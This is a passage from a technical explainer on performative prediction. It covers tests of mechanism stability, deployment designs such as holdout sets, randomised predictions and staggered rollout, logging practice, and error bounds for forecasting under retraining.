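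The way an analyst divides the data can also invalidate the test. Pfister and colleagues show that grouping observations by a variable that the outcome affects can make a constant mechanism appear to change. A bank would have this problem if it updated its model whenever defaults were unusually high. Default rates would be high before each update because they triggered it, and they would tend to fall afterwards even if nothing had changed the mechanism. The bank could avoid this by updating on fixed dates.

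Yes-or-no outcomes such as default don't fit the model's assumption of normal noise. For these, the likelihood-ratio test above applies the same idea to one chosen set of parents.

### Surviving past and future updates

Econometricians have a name for a relation that survives changes in its inputs. Write the joint distribution of an outcome $y$ and its inputs $z$ as

$$P(y,z)=P(y\mid z;\phi_1)\,P(z;\phi_2).$$

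In their work on the concept, Engle, Hendry and Richard, in *Exogeneity*, called the inputs super exogenous if two conditions hold. First, the analyst can learn the parameters of interest from $P(y\mid z)$ alone, without modelling the inputs. Second, $\phi_1$ stays the same when an intervention changes $\phi_2$. Hendry and Santos state the second condition as

$$\frac{\partial\phi_1}{\partial\phi_2}=0\quad\text{for all }\phi_2\in C,$$

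where $C$ is a limited class of interventions, because no relation survives every possible change. For a deployed predictor, $y$ is the outcome and $z$ contains the features and predictions. An update changes $\phi_2$, and the question is whether the outcome mechanism $\phi_1$ stays the same.

Hendry and Santos test this in two stages. They first search for shifts in the inputs by adding an indicator for every observation, in batches, and keeping the significant ones. They then add these indicators to the model of the outcome. If the indicators still help to predict the outcome after accounting for the inputs, the relation between inputs and outcome changed when the inputs shifted. An institution already knows when it updated its predictor, so it can skip the search and add an indicator for each version.

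In the earlier example of hospital days, versions with $\theta=0.5$ and $\theta=1.0$ produced slopes of 0.55 and 0.40, from which the analyst calculated $a=-0.30$ and $b=0.70$. Any two slopes fit this model exactly, so they can't test it. A third version with $\theta=0.8$ should produce a slope of $0.70-0.30\times0.8=0.46$. If the hospital instead observes 0.52, with a standard error of 0.01 on each slope, the data refute the assumption that $a$ and $b$ were constant across all three versions. A slope of 0.46 would support the assumption, although drift that happened to move in step with $\theta$ would produce the same result.

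The same model implies a slope of 0.10 for a future version with $\theta=2$, but the past updates didn't test a version that far from those in use. Engle and colleagues, quoted in Vansteenberghe's *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026), explain that data can refute super exogeneity for past changes, but that super exogeneity for all changes "must remain a conjecture until refuted". Ten small, secret updates that left the mechanism intact are good evidence about an eleventh of the same kind, but much weaker evidence about a large update or about publishing the formula.

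Economists disagree about how much to infer when such tests find no change. Vansteenberghe describes a dispute over the Lucas critique in models of monetary policy. Lindé concluded in 2001 that in small samples the super-exogeneity test can't detect whether the critique matters in practice. Rudebusch argued in 2005 that low power was unlikely to explain why tests had failed to detect structural shifts. The hospital's power calculation illustrates Lindé's concern, since the test there misses most six-point changes between adjacent months.

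A relation that has survived a very large change is more persuasive, but the kind of change still matters. In *What Does it Take to Control Global Temperatures?*, Chevillon and Kurita (2024) estimate two long-run relations between the economy and the climate from the year 1000 to 2008. They take the stability of these relations through the industrial revolution as a sign that the relations would also survive climate policy. Yet the industrial revolution increased emissions, and the period contains almost no policies to reduce them. One of the relations also includes a trend that begins in 1800, so it is stable only after allowing for that trend.

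### Grading the risk and declining to answer

*Causal-Audit* (Ruiz, Arana-Catania and colleagues, 2026) presents software that checks a dataset before an analyst uses it to learn a causal graph. The software measures possible problems, such as trends, sudden breaks, missing data and unstable coefficients, and converts them into four risk scores between 0 and 1. Each score estimates the probability that a graph-learning method will fail, meaning that more than half of the arrows it reports are spurious or that it misses more than 80% of the real ones. The software then recommends a method or makes no recommendation.

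The underlying rule compares the costs. Let a good graph be worth $u_+$, a failed one cost $u_-$, and abstaining cost $u_0$. Using a method with failure probability $R$ is better than abstaining if

$$R<\frac{u_++u_0}{u_++u_-}.$$

If a good graph scores 1, a failure scores −9 and abstaining scores −1, the analyst should proceed only when the risk of failure is below 20%. In practice, Ruiz and colleagues set the software's thresholds by experiment, so that the methods it recommends are expected to fail less than 20% of the time.

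The tests of the software used synthetic datasets with ten kinds of problem. Running a method on every dataset gave a false positive rate of 0.38. The software made a recommendation for 68% of the datasets, and the false positive rate among those was 0.14. It abstained on 117 of the 150 datasets with severe problems. The scores became less accurate on combinations of problems absent from their training data.

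On 21 datasets from other sources, every decision agreed with what the researchers expected from the datasets' descriptions. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they had not yet checked whether the recommended methods found the right graphs on those datasets. Seven of the decisions are also hard to reconcile with the paper's rule to abstain if any risk score exceeds 0.90, since those datasets received a recommendation despite a score of 1.00. For three of the seven, the paper attributes the score to overlap among many recorded variables rather than a hidden common cause.

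The software's definition of stationarity is also a problem for a deployed predictor, because it requires the joint distribution of the variables to stay constant, not just the mechanisms. The software might therefore abstain on data that would support tying the outcome mechanism. An institution that wanted a similar tool would have to calibrate it on simulated deployments, some with constant mechanisms and some without, and measure how often tying led to a bad forecast.

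## Deploying the predictor so that drift and its own effects can be separated

Tests on past records can use only the comparisons that the deployment made possible. If a hospital replaces one deterministic version of a predictor with another everywhere on the same day, the tests can't separate drift from the predictor's effect without further assumptions. An institution that plans ahead can make sure that some people or sites receive a different prediction, or none, while experiencing the same drift.

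| Design | What it identifies | What it still assumes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised predictions | The effect of giving one prediction instead of another | One person's prediction doesn't affect other people, and staff take random predictions seriously | Many people get a wrong prediction |
| Alternating predictions | Whether predictions change which cases arrive later | Nothing else changes in step with the alternation | Many people get a wrong prediction |
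| Holdout set | The risk without a score, and the effect of the current version | People in the set get the care they would get if no score existed | Some people go without a useful score |
| Staggered rollout | The effect of deploying a version at a site | All sites would have drifted equally | Some sites wait |

### Randomised predictions

*Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl) describes a test for yes-or-no predictions. The software assigns each person a prediction by coin flip, ignoring their features, and the institution records the outcome. The analyst then compares outcome rates between the yes and no groups with a chi-squared test or Fisher's exact test. Because a coin flip formed the groups, the prediction is the only systematic difference between them. An ordinary predictor can't provide this comparison because it is meant to put high-risk people in one group and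 low-risk people in the other.

Drift cancels out when the two groups are compared because both are observed in the same time slice. Suppose 20% of borrowers with a favourable prediction default and 30% of those with an unfavourable one. When the bank repeats the test a year later, the rates are 24% and 34%. The effect of the prediction is 10 percentage points both times, and drift has added 4 points to both rates. Detecting a change in the effect takes about twice as many people per group as detecting an effect of the same size, because the analyst compares four estimated rates instead of two.

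If the outcome rates in the two groups are $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$, with average $\bar\alpha$, the paper's estimate of the number of people needed in each group simplifies to

$$N=\chi^2\,\frac{2\bar\alpha\,(1-\bar\alpha)}{(\alpha_1-\alpha_0)^2},$$

where $\chi^2=3.841$ is the threshold for a test at the 5% level. To derive it, Gower-Winter and Krempl fill in the table of outcomes that $N$ people per group would produce on average, calculate the chi-squared statistic for that table, set it equal to the threshold and solve for $N$. Rates of 20% and 30% require about 144 people per group. Rates of 20% and 22% require about 3,190, because the difference enters as a square.

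These numbers are too low for planning a study. With 144 people per group, the average table only just reaches the threshold, so chance variation takes the actual result below it about half the time. The conventional target is an 80% chance of detection, which requires

$$N=(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{\alpha_0(1-\alpha_0)+\alpha_1(1-\alpha_1)}{(\alpha_0-\alpha_1)^2}.$$

Here 1.96 is the usual threshold for a standardised difference, and 0.84 is the extra margin that keeps four results in five above it. The formula gives about 290 people per group when the rates are 20% and 30%, and about 6,500 when they are 20% and 22%.

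Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "region of indistinguishability" for the effects that are too small to detect with a given number of people. By their formula, if there are 1,000 people per group and the rate in one group is 20%, any rate from 20% to about 23.6% in the other group falls in this region.

The test can also miss a large effect that differs between people. Suppose an unfavourable prediction makes half of all borrowers 10 percentage points more likely to default, because they pay more interest, and the other half 10 percentage points less likely, because they take it as a warning. The overall default rates are then equal. Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge that in such cases a positive result is still valid but a negative one doesn't show that predictions have no effect.

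They knew of no dataset collected to study such effects, so they used records from the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN, which had randomly placed some recommended items on the left, centre or right of the page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome, and found an effect for men's items (p = 0.014) but not for women's (p = 0.87). The effect was so small that tests on samples of 100,000 detected it only 52% of the time. A position on a page is not really a prediction, so the study mainly illustrates how much data is needed to detect a small effect.

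Everyone in the test gets a random prediction, which would be unacceptable for a decision about life-saving treatment. Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest testing while the institution is still collecting training data, so that nobody loses access to a working model. But if staff know that the predictions are random, they may ignore the predictions, and the test will understate the effect of a model they trust. Outcomes also take time, so a lender interested in defaults within two years must wait two years for the full result.

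Randomisation doesn't need separate computer systems. *Development to implementation to evaluation* (Morrison, Overley et al., 2026) describes a trial of a machine-learning algorithm for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team built patient selection, randomisation and the resulting medication alerts into the electronic health record of six hospitals, using its standard tools.

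### Alternating predictions

Predictions can also affect who arrives next. If a bank approves a certain kind of applicant, for example, satisfied borrowers may recommend it to people like themselves. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, developed the CheckerBoard detector to look for such effects in a stream of cases. It works in three steps:

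1. The software divides the range of one feature into bands and labels neighbouring bands 0 and 1 alternately, ignoring the model. After a fixed number of cases, called the trial length, it swaps all the labels. Most of the experiments used two bands, a trial length of 1,000 and 100,000 cases, which makes 100 trials.
2. The analyst compares the first 100 cases of each trial with the last 100. For each class, one number records how the share of correctly labelled cases changed, and another does the same for incorrectly labelled cases.
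3. A Mann–Whitney test, which compares two lists of numbers by their ranks, checks whether the changes for correctly and incorrectly labelled cases differ over all trials.

If approved borrowers attract similar applicants, the share of correctly approved cases rises during each trial in whichever band the software is approving. Exogenous drift usually would not change direction at each swap.

The table shows how often the detector reported an effect in two of the tests on simulated clusters of cases. In these simulations, each correctly labelled case made its cluster more or less common by an amount $\sigma$, the strength of the effect.

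| Strength $\sigma$ | Predictions make similar cases rarer | Predictions make similar cases more common, in one class only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no effect) | 10% | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 4% | 10% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 72% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 96% |

Across the experiments, the detector reported a non-existent effect in 0% to 20% of runs. Gower-Winter and colleagues consider this low, but it was sometimes far above the test's 1% significance level. A bank should therefore repeat the procedure rather than act on a single detection.

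Exogenous drift can hide the signal or produce a false one. When the simulated clusters moved suddenly, the detection rate fell moderately, or sharply if the moves came more often than the swaps. Gradual drift did little harm in most simulations. But if a cluster drifts from one band into another before a trial ends, the detector can mistake this for an effect of the predictions, or miss a real effect. A weekly cycle would cause similar trouble for a bank that swapped labels every week.

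Longer trials make effects easier to detect because responses have more time to build up, but they also leave more time for drift. This trade-off is harder when responses are slow. In the earlier lending example, a new version would eventually raise the default rate by 6 points, but only a quarter of borrowers respond in each slice. If the bank alternates between the old and new versions every slice, the default rates under the two versions soon differ by only 0.9 points. If it alternates every 12 slices and compares the last slice under each version, the difference is 5.6 points, but with quarterly slices, this leaves three years for drift between swaps. *Supplemental Appendix for Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2025) describes how analysts of treatments that switch on and off assume either that past treatment has no effect on later outcomes or that its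 effect ends after a known number of periods.

The detector also works poorly alongside a live model. It detected a simulated effect in every run with no live model, in 58% of runs when a simple threshold model labelled a quarter of the cases, and in 4% when that model labelled half. The live model had pushed the population into a stable state, so there was little change left to detect. Gower-Winter and colleagues suggest running the detector first and then gradually handing cases to the model.

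ADWIN, an ordinary drift detector that monitors the features, did better than CheckerBoard with the threshold model at all but the weakest effect, but it doesn't show whether the predictor caused the drift. CheckerBoard failed entirely on credit-card data in which only 0.172% of transactions were fraudulent. All of these results come from simulated data or from real datasets to which the researchers had added an effect, so CheckerBoard's performance in practice is unknown. It also requires the institution to deliberately misclassify people, as coin-flip predictions do.

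### Holdout sets

*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a hospital avoid wrong predictions by not computing scores for a randomly chosen group of patients. Staff treat these patients by their ordinary judgement, with the same treatments available. In the causal graph, scored patients' features affect their outcomes both directly and through the score and the staff's response to it, while patients in the holdout set have only the direct path. The hospital trains the next version on the holdout set alone, which avoids the bias from naively retraining on patients whose care the score may have influenced.

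The hospital can't replace the holdout set with patients who received a score but no treatment, because staff had reasons not to treat them.

The holdout set also measures drift, because the score does not affect its outcomes. In the earlier example, days in hospital rise with a severity index at a rate of $b$ without predictions and $b+a\theta$ with them. Suppose the slope in the first slice is 0.70 in the holdout set and 0.55 among scored patients, with $\theta=0.5$. Then $b=0.70$ and $a=-0.30$. If the slopes in the next slice are 0.76 and 0.51, with $\theta=1.0$, then $b$ has risen to 0.76 and $a$ has changed to $-0.25$. The hospital can calculate $a$ and $b$ in every slice even though both change. The linear form is still an assumption, because the hospital observes patients at each severity level only without a score or with the one score that the current version gives.

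**Choosing the size.** A larger holdout set makes the next version more accurate, but more patients go without a score. If $N$ patients are available and $n$ of them are held out, the total expected cost is

$$\ell(n)=k_1n+k_2(n)\,(N-n).$$

Here $k_1$ is the average cost of a patient without a score, measured for example in emergency admissions, and $k_2(n)$ is the average cost of a patient whose score comes from a model trained on $n$ people. The best holdout size is where the added cost of holding out one more patient equals the reduction in cost from a better model.

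For a simple case, let $k_2(n)=c+a/n$, where $c$ is the cost with a perfect model and $a$ now measures how much the cost rises when training data are scarce. The cost is then lowest at

$$n=\sqrt{\frac{aN}{k_1-c}} .$$

If a perfect model would prevent one admission per 100 patients, so that $k_1-c=0.01$, and if $a=1$ and $N=100{,}000$, the best holdout size is about 3,160 patients, or 3.2% of the total. Larger institutions can hold out a smaller share. With 400,000 patients, the best size doubles to about 6,320, or 1.6% of the total.

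Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues applied their method to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that doctors can often prevent with aspirin. For a population with 400,000 pregnancies between updates, one version of the method gave a holdout set of 10,271 women and another gave 13,313. The expected numbers of cases were nearly the same, at 8,172 and 8,164, so the exact size hardly matters near the optimum. The researchers recommend erring on the large side, because a set that is too small can do much more harm than one that is too large. The figures are only illustrative, because the researchers had to simulate the training data and their printed calculation of $k_1$ multiplies the risk of treated women by 0.37, the reduction due to aspirin, instead of by 0.63, the risk that remains.

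A holdout set raises an ethical objection because its patients go without a score that the hospital believes would help them. In ordinary clinical trials, uncertainty about which treatment is better justifies randomisation, but a hospital that already trusts its score can't use this argument.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that without a holdout set the score becomes inaccurate for everyone, whereas a holdout set limits the harm to its members. They prove that, under their assumptions, the total cost of never updating or of naive retraining grows at least in proportion to the population size $N$, while the cost with well-chosen holdout sets and update intervals grows only as $N^{2/3}$. They accept that this reply fails where leaving even one person without a score is unacceptable.

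The reply is also weaker if the hospital records treatments well enough to estimate risk under each one. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues doubt that this is usually possible, because it is hard to tell how much the score influenced a doctor's decision.

In *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) argue that whether a holdout set is ethical depends on the score. They consider one defensible for a Scottish score that estimates the risk of emergency admission within a year, because general practitioners have other information about these patients and any harm would probably be small and slow. For a system that checks hospital patients for sepsis every 15 minutes, they judge that a holdout set would grossly violate research ethics, even if patients consented.

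Asking for consent can also bias the holdout set, because volunteers may differ from other patients. Choosing whole hospitals at random would give all patients in a hospital the same standard of care, but the chosen hospitals may not represent the rest. Chislett and colleagues warn that choosing holdout sets at random without consent could damage trust in the health system.

Doctors may also learn from the scores which kinds of patients are at risk, and apply that knowledge to patients in the holdout set. The hospital would then mistake part of the predictor's effect for drift. Assigning different doctors to the two groups helps prevent this.

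Hiding the score from all staff for a while is a less controversial way to get outcomes unaffected by predictions. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports that Great Ormond Street Hospital ran a model on 1,052 admissions over six months and stored its predictions where clinicians couldn't see them. A hidden period like this gives a good baseline, but it can't measure drift after staff start to see the predictions.

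### Staggered rollout

An institution with several sites can deploy a new version of the predictor at some of them first. Suppose two groups of hospitals each have an outcome rate of 0.60. One group switches to the new version while the other waits.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites that switch | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| Sites that wait | 0.60 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| Difference | 0 | −0.15 | −0.15 |

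The waiting sites drifted by −0.05, so the effect of the new version is $-0.20-(-0.05)=-0.15$. This method, called difference-in-differences, doesn't require the two groups to start at the same level. If the waiting sites had gone from 0.50 to 0.45, the estimate would still be −0.15.

With $S=1$ for sites that switch and $Y^0_{\text{after}}$ for the outcome a site would have had without switching, the central assumption is

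$$\mathbb E[Y^0_{\text{after}}-Y_{\text{before}}\mid S=1]=\mathbb E[Y^0_{\text{after}}-Y_{\text{before}}\mid S=0].$$

Under the parallel trends assumption, the mechanism no longer has to stay constant over time, but it must drift equally at all sites. The estimate also covers effects of the rule as a whole that randomising individual predictions would miss, such as patients choosing a different hospital because of its triage system.

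The choice of sites affects how plausible equal drift is. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) gives the example of an employment agency that tries out a model either in Bavaria or in randomly chosen job centres across Germany. Bavaria's labour market may drift differently from the rest of the country's. Random selection makes drift equal on average, but chance differences can be large with only a few sites, and adding more people per site won't remove them.

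Earlier data can show whether the groups were already diverging. Suppose the rate at the switching sites had been falling by 0.03 more per period than at the waiting sites. *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) shows how to project such a trend forward instead of assuming that it stops. The switching sites would then have fallen by 0.08 without the new version, so its effect is −0.12. This projection requires several periods of data from before the switch and assumes that the trend would have continued.

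A Welsh trial shows why waiting sites are useful. *Predictive risk stratification model* describes a plan to give general practices a score for the risk of emergency hospital admission in random order, with all practices starting as controls. *Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care* reports the results for 32 practices and 230,099 people. The score was meant to help doctors keep patients out of hospital, but emergency admissions rose by about 1% and health-service costs by £76 per person. At around the same time, the Welsh health service began paying practices to focus on high-risk patients, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have mixed the effects of the two changes. However, the trial measured the combined effect of the score and the training and support that practices received with it.

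**Spillovers.** The new version may also affect the waiting sites. Suppose it frees hospital beds that neighbouring sites can use, which lowers the rate at the waiting sites by 0.02. Their rate then falls to 0.53 instead of 0.55, so the analyst estimates a drift of −0.07 and an effect of −0.13 instead of −0.15. If the switching sites instead drew nurses away from their neighbours and raised the rate there, the analyst would overestimate the benefit. Random assignment doesn't prevent either error. *Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017) shows that spillovers can push the measured difference towards zero in randomised studies.

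Butts (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers*, suggests that spillovers may explain why two studies disagreed about a US programme to attract businesses to poor neighbourhoods. One compared these neighbourhoods with distant ones and found that poverty fell. The other compared them with areas within 1,000 feet, which may also have benefited, and found no significant effect. To remove this bias, the analyst can mark all sites close enough to be affected and estimate drift from the others. Butts shows that this requires only a maximum distance for spillovers, but a larger distance leaves fewer sites for comparison. For a bank, the relevant distance may not be geographic, since rejected applicants can apply online to another branch.

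**Anticipation.** Staff may change their behaviour before the switch because they know it is coming. Suppose the switching sites follow up more patients after the announcement, and their rate falls from 0.60 to 0.57 before the new version arrives. Measured from 0.57, their rate changes by −0.17 and the estimated effect is only −0.12.

Piccininni, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Stensrud (2025), in *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies*, point out that the usual formal assumption, that later treatment doesn't affect earlier outcomes, is trivially true because causes precede effects. But the plan to switch can change earlier outcomes, so they treat the plan as a separate variable and ask whether it does. If the analyst uses as the baseline the last period before the announcement, when both groups were at 0.60, the estimate is −0.15, which is the effect of the whole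 decision to deploy. *Comparative Evaluation of Difference in Differences Methods for Staggered Adoption Interventions* (2025) notes that methods for staggered rollouts assume that the analyst knows how far ahead people can react.

Once every site has switched, no site is left as a comparison for measuring drift. The institution can keep a few sites on the old version or stagger the next update as well. If it retrains the predictor and updates the early sites while others are still waiting to switch, the analyst must treat each version separately.

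### What to log

None of these designs works if the institution can't reconstruct who received which prediction. For each case, it should record:

- the prediction as staff or the person saw it, or the fact that nobody saw one;
- the model version and the exact inputs;
- the group to which chance assigned the person or site, and the probability of that assignment;
- the dates of the prediction, the action and the outcome;
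- the action taken, including a decision to do nothing.

For example, a hospital's log might record that on 3 March version 7 estimated a patient's readmission risk at 34%, and that the patient had a 97% chance of being in the scored group. It might also record that a nurse opened the score that afternoon and phoned the patient two days later, and that the patient was not readmitted within 30 days. The hospital also needs a separate list of changes to the thresholds for action and of the dates when it announced and deployed each version at each site.

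Actions are usually the hardest part to record. According to Chislett and colleagues, most UK healthcare settings lack the digital systems to record them. A holdout set or a staggered rollout can still measure the predictor's total effect in these settings, because neither requires data on what staff did. But without that data, the analyst can't tell whether a weaker effect means that the treatment works less well or that staff have stopped following the score.

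## Forecasting later deployments with a copied mechanism

Even a complete log covers only past deployments. To forecast the next one, the analyst must assume something about how its mechanisms relate to those of earlier deployments. A fully untied model makes no such assumption.

Full tying links past slices to the next one most strongly, because it gives them all the same parameters. The random-walk and hidden-regime models link them more weakly, by tying the rule that governs how the parameters change. The analyst can also copy the mechanism and assume only that the true one will stay within a stated distance of the copy. This gives a range of forecasts whose width depends on how errors build up over the slices.

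### How the error grows with the horizon

Suppose 5% of a bank's customers who are up to date fall into arrears in the next month, and 55% of those in arrears are still in arrears a month later. If these probabilities stay constant, the share in arrears settles at 10%. The bank copies these probabilities forward to forecast the share $h$ months ahead.

Let $T$ be the copied transition matrix and $T_h$ the true one in month $h$. Let $q_h$ be the forecast distribution and $p_h$ the true one. Total variation distance, written $d$, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If the true transition from any state differs from the copy by at most $\varepsilon$, then

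$$d(p_h,q_h)\le \underbrace{d(T_hp_{h-1},\,Tp_{h-1})}_{\text{new error}}+\underbrace{d(Tp_{h-1},\,Tq_{h-1})}_{\text{old error, carried forward}}\le \varepsilon+\gamma\,d(p_{h-1},q_{h-1}).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the factor by which the copied transition shrinks differences between distributions. It is at most 1, because applying the same transition to two distributions can't move them further apart. If the forecast starts from the correct distribution, repeating the step gives

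$$d(p_h,q_h)\le\varepsilon\,(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots+\gamma^{h-1}).$$

The right side equals $h\varepsilon$ when $\gamma=1$ and is at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ when $\gamma<1$. For example, with $\varepsilon=0.02$, the bound after ten slices is 0.20 if $\gamma=1$, but if $\gamma=0.5$ it is at most 0.04 at any horizon.

Škulj (2016), in *Perturbation bounds and degree of imprecision for uniquely convergent imprecise Markov chains*, proves a more general version that also allows for an error in the starting distribution. That error shrinks by a factor of $\gamma$ in each slice. Rudolf and Schweizer (2015), in *Perturbation theory for Markov chains via Wasserstein distance*, derive a similar bound and note that a process that settles quickly is insensitive to errors in its transitions.

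$\gamma$ is the largest distance between the next-slice distributions from any two starting states. For the bank, it is $0.55-0.05=0.5$. If both of the bank's true probabilities are 2 percentage points higher, the share in arrears rises from 10% to 12%, then 13%, then 13.5%, and approaches 14%, so the error approaches the bound of 4 points. Errors in the two probabilities can also cancel. If the true probabilities are 4.8% and 56.8%, the share stays at exactly 10%.

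The bound $h\varepsilon$ applies when the effects of earlier errors don't fade. Suppose the copied mechanism implies that no customer ever leaves the bank, but 2% actually leave each month and never return. After ten months 18.3% have left, close to the bound of 20%. After 100 months $1-0.98^{100}$, or 87%, have left, but $h\varepsilon$ is 2, which is useless because total variation can't exceed 1. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel, 2024) found the same weakness in standard error bounds for reinforcement learning, where a program chooses actions using an imperfect model of its environment. The paper's replacement bound grows less than proportionally with the error in the transitions.

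These bounds require $\varepsilon$ to hold for every starting state. Suppose the bank's copy is exactly right for the 90% of customers who are up to date and wrong by 20 percentage points for the 10% in arrears. The average error is only 2 points, but $\varepsilon$ is 0.20, and the forecast gets worse if a recession pushes more people into arrears. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that error growing in proportion to the horizon is generally the best one can hope for. When forecasts deteriorate faster, the likely reason is that the modeller measured one-step error in a way that doesn't fit the theory.

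### Feedback can make errors grow

The bank's calculation leaves out retraining. If the forecast includes later versions of the predictor, an error in one slice's forecast data changes the predictor retrained on that data, which in turn changes the next slice's data. The error can therefore grow from slice to slice.

For numerical quantities such as incomes or predictor parameters, researchers often use Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into another. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) bounds the error over several steps using the one-step error and the transition's Lipschitz constant $K$, the largest factor by which the transition can multiply a distance. The bound is a sum of the same form as before, with $K$ in place of $\gamma$, but $K$ can exceed 1.

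*Performative Learning Theory* uses such a sum to bound how far repeated retraining can move a sample from where it started. The factor is $s(1+L_a)$, where $s$ is the population's sensitivity to its own past and to the predictor, and $L_a$ is the retrained model's sensitivity to its data. The bound levels off if the factor is below 1, grows linearly if it equals 1, and grows exponentially if it is above 1. In the earlier example of a population with memory, $s=0.6$ and $L_a=1$, so the factor is 1.2. A forecast error of 0.02 in each slice then adds up to 0.52 after ten slices.

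The paper also calculates a bound of this kind for 60,147 German residents who lost their jobs in 2012. Within two weeks, at least one recorded feature had changed for 1,816 of them. The researchers treated these changes as responses to a model and refitted the model. With 95% confidence, the refitted model's average loss is at most about 0.3 higher in the original population than in the changed sample. This guarantee is weak because a model that gives everyone a 50% probability has a loss of only 0.69.

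### A wrong copy can reverse the conclusion

In the earlier hospital example, a patient's untreated risk is 0.6, and a score lowers it by $k$ times the score's value. Each year's observed risk becomes the next year's score. Suppose the hospital estimates $k=0.8$ in the first year and copies that value to every later year. The forecast risk then settles at $0.6/1.8$, or about 0.33. But if staff come to rely more on the score, $k$ may rise by 0.05 a year until it reaches 1.1.

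| Year | Forecast risk with $k=0.8$ | Actual $k$ | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0% | 0.80 | 12.0% |
| 2 | 50.4% | 0.85 | 49.8% |
| 3 | 19.7% | 0.90 | 15.2% |
| 4 | 44.3% | 0.95 | 45.6% |
| 9 | 29.8% | 1.10 | 6.9% |
| 10 | 36.2% | 1.10 | 52.4% |

In year 4 the forecast is wrong by only 1.3 percentage points, which gives little warning of the larger errors to come. By year 10 the forecast implies that the score has nearly settled, but the actual risk swings by more than 45 points from one year to the next. From year 13 the actual risk alternates between 0 and 60%.

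When $k=1.1$, there is still a correct score, $0.6/2.1$, or about 29%. If the hospital published exactly that score, the actual risk would match it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount that in the 1950s, Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed that such a self-consistent prediction exists whenever the outcome lies in a fixed range and responds continuously to the prediction. But retraining may not find it. At $k=1.1$, each retraining moves the score further from the correct one until the risk reaches zero.

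### Performative stability and the retraining theorem

Perdomo and colleagues call a version of a predictor performatively stable if no other version has a lower loss on the data that it produces:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{PS}}=\arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal D(\theta_{\mathrm{PS}})}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big],$$

where $z$ contains a person's features and outcome. An institution that deploys this version and retrains gets the same version back. Their theorem gives conditions under which repeated retraining leads there from any starting point. It assumes a fixed distribution map $\mathcal D$ and uses three constants:

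- $\varepsilon$ is the population's sensitivity. Changing the predictor by some amount moves the distribution by at most $\varepsilon$ times that amount. (This is the usual symbol, unrelated to the one-slice error above.)
- $\beta$ limits how much the gradient of the loss changes when a data point moves.
- $\mu$ is the least curvature of the loss as the predictor's parameters change, and must be positive.

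Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a short proof. Suppose two versions differ by an amount $r$. The data they produce differ by at most $\varepsilon r$, so the average gradients differ by at most $\beta\varepsilon r$. Because the loss has curvature of at least $\mu$, the versions that retraining yields differ by at most $\beta\varepsilon r/\mu$. If one of the two original versions is the stable one, this gives

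$$\|\theta_{t+1}-\theta_{\mathrm{PS}}\|\le\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\mu}\,\|\theta_t-\theta_{\mathrm{PS}}\|.$$

Retraining therefore converges if $\varepsilon\beta/\mu<1$. In the hospital example with squared error, $\beta=\mu$ and $\varepsilon=k$, so the condition is $k<1$. With $k=0.8$, each retraining removes a fifth of the remaining gap. Perdomo and colleagues showed that convergence is not guaranteed if limited sensitivity, a smooth gradient or positive curvature is missing.

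A stable version may not have the lowest error. In the $k=0.8$ example, the stable score of 0.333 has an expected squared error of 0.222. A score of 0.385 has a lower error, 0.215, even though it overstates the resulting risk of 0.292 by about nine percentage points. The higher score leads staff to intervene more, which makes the outcome rarer and, in this range, easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish steering the population in this way from learning about it. They compare stable points to echo chambers because the data at a stable point never contradict the model that produced them.

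Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that an institution can check stability with data from the current deployment alone, but to check optimality it has to know how the population would react to every other version of the predictor. Forecasting that retraining will settle therefore does not show that the result will be desirable.

The theorem's forecast assumes that the same mechanism is copied to every later deployment. If the true map changes, the stable point can move or retraining can stop converging, as it did when $k$ passed 1.

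### When part of the population drifts for other reasons

Lee and Zrnic study retraining under the map introduced earlier, $\mathcal D_t(\theta)=(1-\alpha_t)\,\mathcal D(\theta)+\alpha_tP_t$, in which the predictor doesn't affect $P_t$. They call this partially performative prediction. Since only a share $1-\alpha_t$ of the data responds to the predictor, the contraction factor becomes

$$q_t=(1-\alpha_t)\,\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\mu}.$$

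If $\varepsilon\beta/\mu=1.2$, the original theorem gives no guarantee. But with $\alpha_t=0.25$ the factor is $0.75\times1.2=0.9$, and each retraining moves the predictor closer to the current stable point. For a hospital with $k=1.2$, $\alpha_t=0.25$ could mean that doctors ignore the score for a quarter of patients, whose risk stays at 0.6, so the average risk falls by only 0.9 times the score.

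However, the stable point moves when $P_t$ or $\alpha_t$ changes. Write $\Delta_t$ for the distance it moves between slices $t$ and $t+1$. If $q$ is the largest contraction factor in any slice, the predictor's distance from the stable point satisfies

$$\|\theta_{t+1}-\theta^{\mathrm{PS}}_{t+1}\|\le q\,\|\theta_t-\theta^{\mathrm{PS}}_t\|+\Delta_t .$$

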